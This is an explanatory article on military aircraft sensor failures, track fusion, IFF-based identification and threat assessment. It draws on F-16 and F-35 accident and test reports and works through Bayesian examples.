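On 6 May 2023, an F-16C from Kunsan Air Base lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after taking off from Osan, and it later crashed. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found that the main attitude display gave false readings after the power loss without indicating a failure. The display kept moving as the pilot moved the controls, which made the fault harder to recognise than a frozen or blank screen would have been.

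Other equipment failed with it. The horizon lines vanished from the head-up display, a radio fault cut the pilot off from everyone else, and the automatic ground collision avoidance system became unavailable. Just over a minute after the power loss, the displayed pitch and bank jumped to zero. The displayed nose position then rose by 18.2 degrees in less than a second while the pilot was commanding the nose down. A fighter can pitch quickly, so a generous rate limit might have accepted that reading. Comparing it with the pilot's commands would have been much more likely to catch the error.

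The pilot noticed that his airspeed and altitude did not match the displayed attitude. He flew through a gap in the clouds for a few seconds, saw the ground and levelled the wings by eye. Back in cloud, the main display showed the nose high and the standby showed it low, and neither matched what he had just seen. He tried following each in turn, but the airspeed and altitude did not respond as expected either time. He ejected 710 feet above the ground, two minutes and 41 seconds after takeoff.

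The second F-16C crashed into the Yellow Sea on 11 December. About 13 minutes after takeoff from Kunsan, its navigation unit failed in dense cloud, which disabled the primary flight instruments. The pilot could tell that these had failed, but the backup standby indicator was misleading. Seventh Air Force's *Air Force releases findings on 2023 Kunsan Air Base F-16C mishap* states that it had already been showing pitch and bank errors. The pilot had noticed the errors earlier in the flight and they had seemed minor, according to The Aviationist's *Embedded GPS/INS Failure and Pilot Disorientation Led to 2023 F-16C Mishap* (2024).

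With the main display gone, the aircraft had no other source of attitude to check the standby against. A wingman flying behind radioed navigation and altitude information, and the pilot descended in search of clear air. The wingman's information conflicted with the standby, and the pilot became more disoriented. He tried to level off at 3,000 feet but was still in cloud, and he ejected at 1,730 feet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* describes the accident as a failure of both the navigation system and its backup.

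Neither investigation could establish why the equipment had failed, because the crashes destroyed the evidence. Recorder data proved that power had been disrupted in the May accident, but The Aviationist calls a temporary power fluctuation only a potential factor in the December one. If power problems caused both failures, adding another display on the same supply would have achieved little.

### What the remedies cost

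For the B-2, the Air Force chose the simplest remedy and changed the preflight orders so that the sensor heaters must be on before anyone calibrates the sensors. This adds some time on the ground and depends on people following the order every time. A computer that blocks calibration while the heaters are off would be a stronger safeguard, but it would require changing and retesting the software, and a broken heater could then ground a bomber.

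Wider spacing on landing keeps jets in the air longer, which matters when a formation is short of fuel. At 150 knots, a jet flies 3,000 feet in about 12 seconds and 9,000 feet in about 36, so the last of four jets lands about 72 seconds later with the wider spacing. The U.S. Air Force board judged the F-35's published guidance inadequate because it set a minimum of 3,000 feet, with more to be added whenever pilots expected a wake. The F-16's manual set at least 6,000 feet in calm winds or a light tailwind. Extra spacing makes a wake encounter less likely, but it doesn't stop smoothing values from adding up, and any other cause of flickering data could set off the same sequence.

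A safe fallback mode would address that weakness. When air data become doubtful, the software could stop using them and hold its control settings at fixed values suited to landing. The aircraft would handle less well. With settings chosen for 150 knots, the surfaces would have only 64 per cent of the expected effect at 120 knots and 144 per cent at 180, so the pilot would have to keep the speed within a narrow band. The developers would also have to test the mode, including every way the software could enter it.

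The F-35 at Hill already had a backup source, and repeatedly switching to and from it caused the crash. A fallback would need to stay engaged at least until the data had been steady for some time. Three seconds of wake turbulence could then leave the pilot with poorer handling for the rest of the landing. Capping the total smoothing value would be a smaller change, but the control surfaces might then jerk when the source switches. A fallback would not have saved the B-2 unless the software had first recognised that its airspeed reading was doubtful.

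When two attitude displays disagree, pilots can stop relying on either and check which one fits the airspeed, altitude and rate of climb. If one display shows the nose well above the horizon while the aircraft is descending and gaining speed, that display is probably wrong. After the December crash, Air Combat Command gave F-16 pilots more training in recognising and correcting instrument faults. Such training takes simulator time and has to be repeated.

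Comparing the instruments also takes time. The F-16 pilots had about two and a half minutes after the power loss in May and about five minutes after the failure in December. The F-35 pilot had seven seconds between the first caution and ejection, too little time for a checklist. In May, the pilot did try to compare the instruments, but neither attitude display agreed with the rest. A procedure for that case needs a last step that does not depend on working out which display is right, such as ejecting before the aircraft falls below a set altitude. If that altitude were too high, pilots would abandon aircraft they could have saved.

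Pilots can avoid some of these situations by staying out of cloud when the standby indicator is already reading wrongly. Sorties would then be cancelled or shortened whenever a small error appears, so commanders would have to decide how large an error to tolerate. Seventh Air Force also reports work to limit the effect of brief power fluctuations on the F-16's flight instruments. That means modifying aircraft across the fleet, which is likely to cost more than training, but it could keep the main display and the ground collision system working when the pilot most needs them. A third attitude source with its own battery could show which of the other two is wrong when they disagree, but it would add weight, maintenance and another instrument that can fail.

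## Combining sensor reports into one consistent picture

Every airspeed probe on an aircraft measures the same airspeed, so software can compare the readings directly. Radar contacts and reports from other aircraft are harder to compare, because the software must first work out how many objects there are and which object each reading belongs to.

### From separate reports to one track

Suppose a fighter is tracking a contact by radar when a second fighter reports a contact close to the same position over a data link. The software first converts both reports to the same time reference and coordinates. If the two fighters' clocks differ by a tenth of a second, a contact flying at 300 metres a second will appear 30 metres from where it should be. A heading error of a tenth of a degree shifts a contact at a range of 100 kilometres by about 175 metres. If all the contacts that both fighters see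 are offset in the same direction, the software can estimate the offset and remove it.

The report also takes time to arrive. A contact moving at 300 metres a second travels 600 metres during a two-second delay, so its reported position is wrong by that much unless the software projects it forward. To do this, the software needs the contact's velocity and the time the measurement was made, not when the report arrived. If the velocity is right to within 20 metres a second, the projection adds at most 40 metres of error while the contact flies straight. If the report has no time stamp and the delay varies between one and three seconds, assuming two seconds can leave an error of 300 metres.

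The next step is data association, the matching of reports to tracks. In one example, the fighter's own track puts the contact 1,000 metres along a line, with a standard deviation of 20 metres, and the aligned report puts it at 1,060 metres, with a standard deviation of 30 metres. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two positions has a standard deviation of √(20² + 30²), or 36 metres. The 60-metre gap is 1.7 times that, so the match is plausible. Software commonly accepts any match within a limit called a gate, which would be 108 metres here if set at three standard deviations. If an uncorrected two-second delay shifted the reported position along the same line, the gap would be at least 540 metres, and the software would start a second track.

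When several contacts are close together, the software should match all the reports to tracks together. Suppose two tracks are at 0 and 100 metres, and reports arrive at 70 and 180. If the software gives the first report to the nearest track, the one at 100, the second report is 180 metres from the remaining track. That is outside the gate, so the software creates a third track, and the track at 0 gets no update. Pairing 70 with 0 and 180 with 100 leaves gaps of 70 and 80 metres, both inside the gate.

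Once it has accepted a match, the software averages the two positions and gives more weight to the less uncertain one. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the positions and *P*₁ and *P*₂ their variances (the squares of the standard deviations), then

1/*P* = 1/*P*₁ + 1/*P*₂ and *x* = *P* × (*x*₁/*P*₁ + *x*₂/*P*₂).

In the example, the variances are 400 and 900. The combined position is about 1,018 metres, with a variance of 277. Its standard deviation is therefore about 17 metres, smaller than for either source alone. The next prediction starts from this updated track. A Kalman filter, the standard tool, repeats this cycle of predicting and correcting with every new measurement.

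The fighter can then share the track. Stevens's *Single Integrated Air Picture* names Link 16 as the main network that the US armed services use to build a shared picture. The other aircraft need the track's uncertainty and measurement time as well as its position, or their software may give a rough or old track too much weight.

### How the errors look on a display

- Two tracks for one aircraft appear as two symbols on nearly the same course, side by side or one behind the other. Delay, misalignment or too narrow a gate can cause this. The pilot may prepare to fight two aircraft when there is only one.
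- One track for two aircraft appears as a single symbol, which may jump sideways as the sensors pick up first one aircraft and then the other. The gate may be too wide, or the sensors may be unable to separate the pair.
- Swapped identities appear after two symbols meet or cross. Each continues with the other's label.
- A stale track keeps moving smoothly along its last known course although no sensor has measured it for some time. It jumps when a new measurement arrives.
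- A track that drops out disappears from the display. If the sensors find the aircraft again, it may return with a new number and no identity.

A single symbol can correctly represent several aircraft. *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (SIAP System Engineering Task Force, 2003), a US military guide to scoring air pictures, describes formation tracks, which deliberately represent a group and include the number of aircraft in it.

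Swapped identities are probably the hardest error to notice, because the display has the right number of symbols and they all move normally. The task force considers track accuracy the central factor in whether closely spaced aircraft swap numbers and identities. One precaution is to mark both identities as doubtful once two contacts get too close for the sensors to separate, and restore them only after new evidence such as an IFF reply. But pilots would then lose identities in crowded airspace, where they need them most.

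When an aircraft's track number changes, information about it can also be lost. If another pilot identified the aircraft by eye ten minutes earlier, that identification may be attached only to the old number. The loss is more dangerous when other sources fail too, as Link 16 and IFF did aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg before it shot down a US Navy fighter in 2024.

Designers can reduce dropouts by letting a track continue longer without a measurement, but that produces more stale tracks. If a contact at 300 metres a second begins a 5 g turn just after its last measurement, it will be more than 2 kilometres from its symbol ten seconds later. Showing the age of the last measurement, or enlarging the symbol as the uncertainty grows, at least lets the crew see that the position may be out of date.

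### Double counting

The weighted average is correct only if the errors in the two reports are independent. Suppose one fighter measures a contact's position with a variance of 100 square metres. It sends the measurement to a second fighter directly and also to a radar aircraft, which passes it on as its own report. If the second fighter's software treats the two reports as independent, it calculates

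1/*P* = 1/100 + 1/100 = 1/50,

which gives a variance of 50. But there was only one measurement, and its variance is still 100. The display would give the standard deviation as 7 metres when it is really 10.

The mistake gets worse if aircraft keep exchanging combined tracks. Suppose two fighters both hold this measurement and combine their tracks five times without any new data. The apparent variance halves each time and falls to about 3 square metres, which is a standard deviation of 1.8 metres. Then a sensor with a standard deviation of 3 metres measures the same contact. Using the apparent variance, the software sets its three-standard-deviation gate at about 10 metres. The true difference between the track and the new measurement has a standard deviation of about 10 metres, so the gate rejects nearly a third of correct matches. Double counting can therefore create duplicate tracks as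 well as make a track look more accurate than it is.

If each measurement carries a record of where it came from, the software can discard repeats. This works well for single measurements, but a track may combine hundreds of them, and every aircraft that relays the track has to preserve the record. Aircraft could share raw measurements instead, but that would send much more data over the link.

Covariance intersection is a way of combining estimates without knowing how their errors are related. It uses a weight ω between 0 and 1:

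1/*P* = ω/*P*₁ + (1 − ω)/*P*₂

*x* = *P* × (ω*x*₁/*P*₁ + (1 − ω)*x*₂/*P*₂).

Because the two weights add up to 1, repeating a report adds no information. In the example,

1/*P* = ω/100 + (1 − ω)/100 = 1/100,

so the variance stays at 100 whatever the value of ω. For a position in two or three dimensions, each *P* becomes a covariance matrix and 1/*P* its inverse. The software usually chooses the ω that makes the combined uncertainty smallest.

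If the two reports were independent, the correct variance would be 50, but covariance intersection would still give 100. The aircraft might then use sensor time on another measurement it didn't need, or the pilot might hold back a justified shot.

The loss is smaller when the sources measure different things well. Suppose one aircraft measures a contact's east-west position with a variance of 100 and its north-south position with a variance of 10,000, while another aircraft, viewing it from the side, has the reverse. With ω at one half, covariance intersection gives a variance of 198 in each direction, while treating the reports as independent would give 99. The cautious result has a standard deviation of 14 metres instead of 10, compared with 100 metres for each aircraft alone in its worse direction.

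Caution can be justified even when no measurement has been counted twice. If two aircraft use different radars but both assume that contacts fly straight, both tracks will lag in the same direction when a contact turns. Covariance intersection allows for that shared error only if each aircraft has stated a large enough uncertainty. If a navigation fault moves both reports 500 metres east, the combined track will also be 500 metres too far east, but its variance will still be 100.

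### Scoring a shared air picture

Analysts score a picture by comparing its tracks with the true positions of the aircraft, usually after an exercise or simulation. Suppose ten aircraft are in an area and one fighter's display shows 11 tracks. Seven of the aircraft have one track each, one has two, and two have none. The other two tracks match no aircraft. The table applies the task force's formulas to this example, with invented figures for the later rows.

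| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Aircraft with at least one track ÷ aircraft present | 8/10 = 80% |
| Clarity: ambiguity | Tracks matched to an aircraft ÷ aircraft with a track (ideally 1) | 9/8 = 1.13 |
| Clarity: spurious tracks | Tracks that match no aircraft ÷ all tracks | 2/11 = 18% |
| Continuity: number changes | (Track numbers used − 1) ÷ time tracked | 3 numbers in 20 minutes = 0.1 changes a minute |
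| Continuity: longest segment | Longest time under one number ÷ time in the area | 9 of 30 minutes = 30% |
| Position accuracy | Square root of the average squared error | Eight tracks 50 metres out and one 600 metres out = 205 metres |
| Commonality | Tracks with the same number, position and identity on every participant's display ÷ tracks held by at least one participant | 6/12 = 50% |

Two of the ten aircraft have no track, even though the total of eleven tracks is nearly right. The accuracy figure of 205 metres is also misleading, since it describes neither the eight good tracks nor the stale one. Analysts can avoid this by reporting the largest errors alongside the average. The task force's accuracy standard depends on how the tracks will be used. Tracks for general awareness need only be accurate enough to match with the right local tracks, while firing on another unit's data requires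 the highest accuracy.

Identification is scored separately. Suppose that, of the eight tracked aircraft, the fighter has identified five correctly and one wrongly, left one unidentified, and given the aircraft with two tracks conflicting labels, one friendly and one hostile. Identification is then 88 per cent complete, because seven of the eight have some identity, but only 63 per cent correct, because five of the eight have entirely correct labels. The more useful figure for a pilot deciding whether to believe a label is 71 per cent, the share of identified aircraft (five of seven) whose labels are entirely correct.

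A high commonality score can be misleading. The task force's default tolerance allows altitudes to differ by up to 20,000 feet before two participants' positions count as different. Even with a strict tolerance, a network could score 100 per cent if every participant had copied the same wrong track. Commonality tends to fall as more participants join, so the task force suggests comparing them in pairs to see whether one aircraft is causing the disagreement.

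No single score is enough, because a change that improves one can worsen another. Starting tracks on weaker evidence raises completeness but adds spurious tracks. Keeping old tracks longer can improve continuity but worsen accuracy. Fairbairn (2006) lists completeness, clarity and continuity as approved military requirements but position accuracy only as a measure of performance, which gave developers a formal reason to favour continuity over accuracy. The task force's scheme has no separate score for delay, although delay can worsen all the other scores.

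The scores also depend on knowing the truth. In a live exercise with airliners passing through, analysts may be unable to tell whether an unexplained track is spurious or a real aircraft that nobody instrumented. The task force suggests comparing participants' pictures when the truth is unknown, but this comparison won't reveal errors that all the pictures share.

### The F-35's test record

The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges weapons independently of the offices that buy them. *Comments on F-35 Testing*, from POGO, a watchdog group that has long criticised the F-35, quotes an early DOT&E report that listed deficiencies in fusion, radar and the data link. Business Insider's *The F-35's onboard software system is having even more problems* quotes the 2014 annual report, in which the director, J. Michael Gilmore, called the fusion of both onboard and outside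 data "still deficient". The infrared cameras had high false-alarm rates and were producing false target tracks, though he noted progress.

The Marine Corps declared its first F-35s ready for combat in July 2015. DOT&E reported deficiencies in their fusion and warned that in combat they would need controllers outside the aircraft to help them avoid threats and find targets. Gilmore (2016) told the Senate in April that the next software release had inherited the fusion problems. In a dense and realistic signal environment, avionics faults caused poor detection and fusion, and formations of several F-35s made this worse. This is consistent with how association works, because four aircraft that each report the same 20 contacts produce 80 reports for the software to match. A test with one aircraft on a quiet range could therefore miss the problem.

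Later that year, DOT&E described the duplicate tracks, saying that two sensors would detect one target and the display would show two, according to POGO's *F-35 Continues to Stumble*. Some pilots switched sensors off to remove the extra symbol, which also discarded measurements that fusion was supposed to use. DOT&E called this workaround "unacceptable for combat". DOT&E's fiscal 2016 chapter, *F-35 JSF*, reports that the armed services had marked 276 deficiencies in combat performance as critical to correct, and that the software delivered that December included attempted fixes for fewer than half of them.

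The clean-up of false and duplicate tracks that Lemons and colleagues described in 2018 may have worked, but the independent evidence is mostly secret. DOT&E finished its main operational assessment in February 2024, but the report is classified (DOT&E, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*). Most of the effectiveness findings are redacted in the public copy of an annex on later software (DOT&E, 2024). The annex does report that new versions often destabilised functions that had worked in earlier ones, so a fusion fault fixed in one version could return in another.

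The newest assessment, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, covers the year to September 2025 and does not mention fusion. This omission is weak evidence that the problem is gone, because DOT&E could not assess the combat effectiveness of the latest software for aircraft with the older computers. Developers had planned three versions of that software and needed at least 13. During the year, testers filed 17 deficiency reports against it, including six in the most severe category. Many of the 17 concerned functions that had worked before, though the most recent version was more stable. Another 158 F-35s had been delivered with new computers, but none was combat-capable, and testers had completed no dedicated operational test of these aircraft.

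F-35 pilots sometimes have to reset the mission systems in flight, which presumably interrupts the fused picture. DOT&E found that the maintenance system cannot log these resets automatically and that pilots have tended not to report them. The maintenance records therefore don't show how often pilots lose the picture, and DOT&E has recommended that the aircraft detect and record each reset.

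## Identifying an aircraft and assessing the threat it poses

A track can give an aircraft's position to within a few metres and still carry the wrong identity. No sensor measures whose side an aircraft is on, so crews and software have to infer it from other evidence. Much of that evidence concerns related facts, such as the aircraft's type or whether anyone expected it to be there.

### What each source can prove

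| Source | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | The contact carries working friendly equipment with current codes | A missing reply means only "unknown" |
| Data-link self-report | A friendly aircraft is reporting this position as its own | If its navigation is wrong, the report and the radar contact appear in different places |
| Flight plan and airspace | Somebody expected an aircraft on this route at this time | Plans change, and an enemy can follow an airliner's route |
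| Radar signature | The contact's size and sometimes its type | It works best from certain angles, and both sides may fly the same type |
| Radio emissions | Which radar the contact carries, and so its likely type | A contact with its radar off gives no evidence, and the match depends on mission data |
| Behaviour | Whether the contact is flying like an airliner, a patrol or an attacker | Harmless aircraft sometimes fly the same way |
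| Visual sighting | Type, markings and perhaps weapons | The pilot usually has to get close, in clear air |

Only the IFF reply and the self-report give direct evidence of an aircraft's allegiance, and both can confirm only that it is friendly. The other sources can suggest that it is an enemy, but usually through evidence of its type or behaviour.

Western forces relied for decades on a version of IFF called Mode 4. Breaking Defense's *Just Like Top Gun* (2020), which draws on the manufacturer Raytheon, reports that the Pentagon ordered that all its systems be converted to the newer Mode 5 by 30 June 2020. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* describes two of the improvements. Transponders delay their replies by random amounts, so replies from aircraft flying close together don't overlap. An armed aircraft can also send a "lethal interrogation" as a last check before firing, and a friendly transponder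 will reply even on standby.

The standby feature matters because friendly aircraft sometimes stay silent on purpose. Army Recognition's *New Raytheon IFF transponders will help protect pilots from friendly fire* (2023) notes that aircraft limit their transmissions to avoid detection, which also makes it harder for allies to identify them. A lethal interrogation can get a reply from a friendly aircraft that is hiding, but not from one whose transponder has failed or has the wrong codes.

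The fault may also lie with the interrogating side. In a joint test off the US East Coast in June 2013, the Navy's Aegis air-defence system could not come online at first because the published start-up procedure for its Mode 5 interrogator was wrong. DOT&E also found that some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identities directly over Link 16 because the services had not all adopted the same version of the message standard. One unit could therefore have a valid reply from an aircraft that another unit still showed as unknown. The Navy corrected the procedure, and the services were working on the software.

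Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US fighter pilot said that a pilot who gets no friendly reply from an aircraft beyond visual range normally then identifies it by eye. He said a switched-off transponder is "not a basis to engage". The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) also describes visual identification as standard across Western militaries when other means fail.

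### How much a missing reply is worth

Silence is still evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. In odds form, the rule is

odds of hostile after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence from an enemy ÷ chance of this evidence from a friend).

The term in brackets is the likelihood ratio. This simplified example assumes that every contact is either an enemy or a friend and that 5 per cent are enemies, so the odds that a contact is an enemy start at 1 to 19. Enemies fail to reply 99 per cent of the time, and friends fail to reply 5 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.99/0.05, or 19.8, which raises the odds to 19.8 to 19. This means the chance that a silent contact is an enemy is about 51 per cent.

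If a squadron takes off with yesterday's codes, so that friendly aircraft overall reply only 70 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.99/0.30, or 3.3. A missing reply then raises the probability that an aircraft is hostile to only about 15 per cent. The operator's screen looks the same in both cases, so to read it correctly the operator needs to know how well IFF is working that day, including on other people's aircraft.

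One way to check the reply rate is to interrogate aircraft already known to be friendly. If six out of 20 fail to answer, the true rate is probably well below 95 per cent, because at 95 per cent, six or more would fail to answer in only about one in 3,000 such checks.

The code problem hardly changes how much a valid reply lowers the chance that an aircraft is hostile. If enemies manage to produce a valid reply 1 per cent of the time, a reply cuts that chance from 5 per cent to about 0.06 per cent when the equipment is working properly, and to about 0.08 per cent when it has the code problem.

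Failure to reply to IFF is even weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile in airspace with civil traffic, because airliners don't carry military codes. Suppose 100 contacts include five enemies, 45 friends and 50 airliners. With IFF working normally, about 57 will not reply, and only five of those, or 9 per cent, are enemies. The crew then needs flight plans and civil transponder signals to pick out the airliners.

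The probability that a silent contact is an enemy also depends on the base rate. In the two-sided example, that probability is 29 per cent if enemies make up 2 per cent of contacts instead of 5, and 69 per cent if they make up 10 per cent.

### Counting the same clue twice

An operator who gets no reply will probably ask again. If a second failure to reply counted as independent evidence, it would multiply the odds that the aircraft is hostile by 19.8 again and raise the probability to 95.4 per cent, just above the 95 per cent threshold for firing a weapon in the earlier example.

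But a friend with a dead transponder will be silent every time. If four of every five silent friends have a lasting fault, and the fifth's antenna was only briefly turned away, then 4 per cent of all friends will be silent twice, compared with about 98 per cent of enemies. The likelihood ratio for both silences is about 24.5, so a second silence raises the chance that the aircraft is hostile only from 51 to 56 per cent.

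The same mistake is harder to spot when the clues look different from one another. A friendly aircraft that has lost electrical power may give no IFF reply, disappear from the data link, fail to answer radio calls and leave its planned route to find an airfield. An observer might count these as four suspicious facts, although the power loss explains all of them.

### The NATO method

NATO has a standard for combining identity evidence, STANAG 4162. The full text is not freely available, but *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, a 2018 Airbus paper by Bodenmüller, explains the process. The IFF numbers below are invented to match the first example.

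1. The software assigns a sensor's report to a track and turns it into a declaration, such as "no reply".
2. A source probability matrix gives the chance of that declaration for each kind of object the sensor can tell apart. Here, a contact with a working transponder and current codes fails to reply 2 per cent of the time, and one without them always fails.
3. A mapping matrix converts this into the categories that the user needs, such as own forces, enemy forces and non-aligned. If 97 per cent of friends and 1 per cent of enemies have working equipment and current codes, friends are silent about 5 per cent of the time and enemies 99 per cent.
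4. The software checks whether the sources contradict one another.
5. It multiplies the likelihoods from all the sources and applies Bayes' rule. The starting odds come from a "force mix ratio", an estimate of how common each category is in the area.
6. A loss table gives the harm from each possible wrong label, and the software recommends the label with the lowest average loss.

The mapping step can handle degraded equipment by using a different matrix. Bodenmüller gives the example of a jammed radar. In the IFF example, if an expired code left 71 per cent of friends with valid equipment, their reply rate would fall to 70 per cent. The calculation gives the right answer only after somebody has noticed the problem and selected the right matrix.

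Multiplication can give absurd results when sources conflict, so the process checks for contradictions. For example, a contact might give a valid IFF reply, from which the software assigns weights of 0.99 to friend, 0.01 to neutral and zero to enemy. Another source might report the same contact attacking friendly forces, with weights of zero, 0.01 and 0.99. After multiplication, only neutral is above zero, so the software would calculate a 100% probability that the contact was neutral, even though both sources made that very unlikely. To catch such conflicts, the process alerts the operator when one source makes a category very likely and another makes it very unlikely. It also compares the combined evidence with the force mix ratio, so that strong evidence of an enemy gets attention where no enemy was expected.

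Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if the sources err independently. The published contents list of NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009 edition, since replaced) includes a chapter on "fusion options regarding dependencies". NATO therefore recognised the problem, but the list does not show how the standard handles it.

A label depends on the loss table as well as the evidence. This invented loss table applies to the silent contact with a 51 per cent chance of being hostile.

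| Label | Loss if it is a friend | Loss if it is an enemy | Average loss at 51 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 20 | 0 | 9.8 |
| Unknown | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Friend | 0 | 10 | 5.1 |

The software would recommend "unknown". If it wrongly counted the second silence as new evidence, the average loss for "hostile" would fall to 0.9, and it would recommend "hostile" instead.

New circumstances can also change the recommended label without any new evidence of identity. Bodenmüller describes separate loss tables for cases such as a contact that enters a self-defence zone. If the loss for labelling an enemy there "unknown" is 20 and the loss for labelling it "friend" is 30, then "unknown" has an average loss of 10.7. The average loss for "hostile" is still 9.8, so it becomes the recommended label, even though the contact is almost as likely to be a friend as an enemy.

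This is a reason to be careful with identities received over a data link. Bodenmüller notes that Link 16 sends only the final result, so the receiving unit cannot tell what it was based on. A fighter could receive "hostile" from a ship using the stricter table and treat it as near-certain. He prefers to share each source's likelihoods so that every unit can apply its own force mix ratio and loss table.

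Even the probability needs some explanation. Krüger and Kratzke (2009), in *Monitoring of reliability in Bayesian identification*, argue that operators need to know how far they can rely on an identification result before they act on it. An early prototype of the NATO process, which Stroscher and Schneider presented in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, gave a recommendation together with the reasons for it. For the silent contact, a useful explanation would be that the assessment depends entirely on one missing reply, so the crew would know that a single look through a camera could settle it.

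### From identity to threat

An enemy transport flying home is hostile but poses little immediate danger. Threat assessment therefore covers, in addition to identity, the contact's capability to do harm, its opportunity to do so from its current position, its probable intent, and the time left before it could do harm.

An aircraft's capability depends mostly on its type. A fighter can carry missiles and a glider cannot, though the fighter may already have fired all of them. Its opportunity to attack depends on geometry as well as distance. A missile that can reach an approaching aircraft 40 kilometres away might have a range of only 15 kilometres against one flying away, because it has to chase its target.

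Time to harm should be counted until the contact can fire, which is well before it arrives. The earlier contact, at 60 kilometres and closing at 600 metres per second, would arrive in 100 seconds. If its missiles have a range of 40 kilometres, it can fire after 33 seconds. If it is a different type with a missile range of 55 kilometres, it can fire after eight seconds. A 500-metre error in its position changes either firing time by less than a second, so here the aircraft's type matters far more than a precise track.

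Intent is the least reliable of these inferences because crews have to judge it from behaviour, which is a poor guide. For example, a contact with a 1 per cent chance of being an attacker might turn towards a warship. If 80 per cent of attackers and 10 per cent of harmless aircraft would make that turn, the chance that the contact is an attacker rises to about 7 per cent. If the ship is beneath a bend in an air route where 60 per cent of harmless aircraft turn the same way, the chance rises to only 1.3 per cent. The crew therefore needs to know what ordinary traffic does at that spot. Even then, the proportion of attackers that would turn is largely a guess, because few crews have records of many real attacks.

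A pilot's intent can also change within seconds, unlike the aircraft's type. An assessment that a patrol is only watching may be correct when it is made but out of date by the time anyone reads it. An enemy pilot can imitate harmless behaviour, and a friendly pilot frightened by a radar pointed at him may manoeuvre like an attacker.

### Ways to score a threat

The simplest method adds points under fixed rules. For example, a contact might get 30 points for giving no IFF reply, 20 for closing, 20 for high speed and 10 for being off the air routes, with a total of 60 or more making it a threat. Crews can see which rules produced the score, and testers can check all 16 combinations of these four rules. But if neither aircraft gives an IFF reply, an airliner approaching at normal cruising speed scores 70, higher than the 60 for a slow attack drone approaching off the air routes.

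Designers can make such points consistent with Bayes' rule by making each point represent a doubling of the odds that the aircraft is hostile. A missing IFF reply is then worth 4.3 points if friends reply 95 per cent of the time but only 1.7 if they reply 70 per cent of the time, so no fixed score can be right in both cases. Adding points also treats every clue as independent, so a system that gives points for speed, for "fighter-like behaviour" and for a short arrival time may be counting speed three times.

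A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link, so it can represent shared causes explicitly. Suppose friendly aircraft are silent on IFF 5 per cent of the time and absent from Link 16 5 per cent of the time, while enemies are never on Link 16. If the two faults are independent, a contact missing from both has a 95 per cent chance of being hostile, using the same starting odds as before. If 2 per cent of friendly aircraft have lost electrical power, which silences both systems, the chance is only about 71 per cent. The network handles this correctly if its designers included power failures and estimated their frequency well. If they left them out, it will make the same mistake as the point score, though its output will look more precise.

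Learned methods estimate the relationships from examples, which may be recorded flights or simulations. They can find combinations that no expert would have written down. Because real attacks are rare, developers have to use exercises and simulated enemies, who fly the way the developers expect. The proportion of threats among the examples can also distort the result. If half of the training examples were threats, an output of 90 per cent means the evidence favours a threat by 9 to 1. On a patrol where 1 per cent of contacts are threats, the same evidence gives a probability of about 8 per cent. Developers can correct for this if they know how common threats are in the new setting, but the crew cannot tell from the displayed percentage whether they have done so.

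These methods can work together. A learned classifier could recognise an aircraft's type from its radar signature, a network could combine that with other evidence, and fixed rules could set the minimum evidence for a declaration. F-35 pilots can already set such a minimum. Probabilities are most useful for things people can count, such as how often friendly transponders fail. Probabilities of intent are mostly educated guesses, so a plain rule that a crew can inspect may be safer than a precise number.

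### Mission data

Identifying an aircraft by its radio emissions depends as much on the files loaded into the radar warning receiver as on the receiver itself. The receiver measures features such as a signal's frequency and the interval between its pulses, then searches the files for a matching entry. For example, a hypothetical file might list a missile radar at 9.0 to 9.2 gigahertz with pulses 400 to 500 microseconds apart, and a ship's navigation radar at 9.1 to 9.4 gigahertz with pulses 450 to 600 microseconds apart. A signal at 9.15 gigahertz with pulses 470 microseconds apart matches both entries, so the result is ambiguous.

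An outdated file can be worse than an ambiguous one. If the enemy adds a mode to the missile radar at 9.3 gigahertz and 520 microseconds, the signal matches only the navigation radar's entry, and the receiver reports a harmless ship without indicating any ambiguity. If a radar has no entry, the receiver can at best report an unknown signal. Widening the range for each entry would catch more new modes but would also make more entries overlap.

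The files also affect what the sensors look for. DOT&E explained in its fiscal 2020 report that the F-35's mission data load directs the sensors' search and supplies the features for identification. A missing entry could therefore cause the aircraft to spend too little time listening in the right place.

A quiet receiver has to be read like a missing IFF reply. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a missile radar is tracking the aircraft, and ignore false alarms. Silence cuts that chance to about 0.3 per cent if the receiver has a current file that recognises 95 per cent of such radars, but only to 1.6 per cent if it has an old file that recognises 70 per cent. Silence also gives no information about heat-seeking missiles, which need no radar. The Aviationist notes that the F-15E has no sensor to warn its crew of them.

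Keeping the files current has long been a problem for the F-35. A laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida produces a separate load for each major region where US F-35s might fight, plus one for testing and training. When the laboratory began work on the files for one software version in the summer of 2017, DOT&E expected a fully verified load to take 12 to 15 months, which it blamed on cumbersome software tools and outdated or incomplete hardware. The programme later planned to release new aircraft software every six months. If a load still took that long, two more versions could arrive before it was ready.

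By 2020 the tools had improved somewhat, and each of the laboratory's two test lines had eight high-quality channels for simulating radar signals, up from three. A 2014 study by the F-35 programme had recommended 16 to 20. DOT&E judged that the laboratory still could not test the files under conditions as demanding as a war against a modern enemy, and that some equipment did not feed signals to the sensors as they would arrive in the open air. Flight tests could have exposed some of the resulting errors, but the programme office had recently cut funding for those tests.

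According to DOT&E, testers began checking the laboratory's defences against cyberattack in fiscal 2024 and planned to continue the following year. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report on the F-35 gives no results from that work and does not assess mission data, so it offers no evidence that the laboratory has caught up.

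## Protecting the inputs against deception, tampering and unfamiliar conditions

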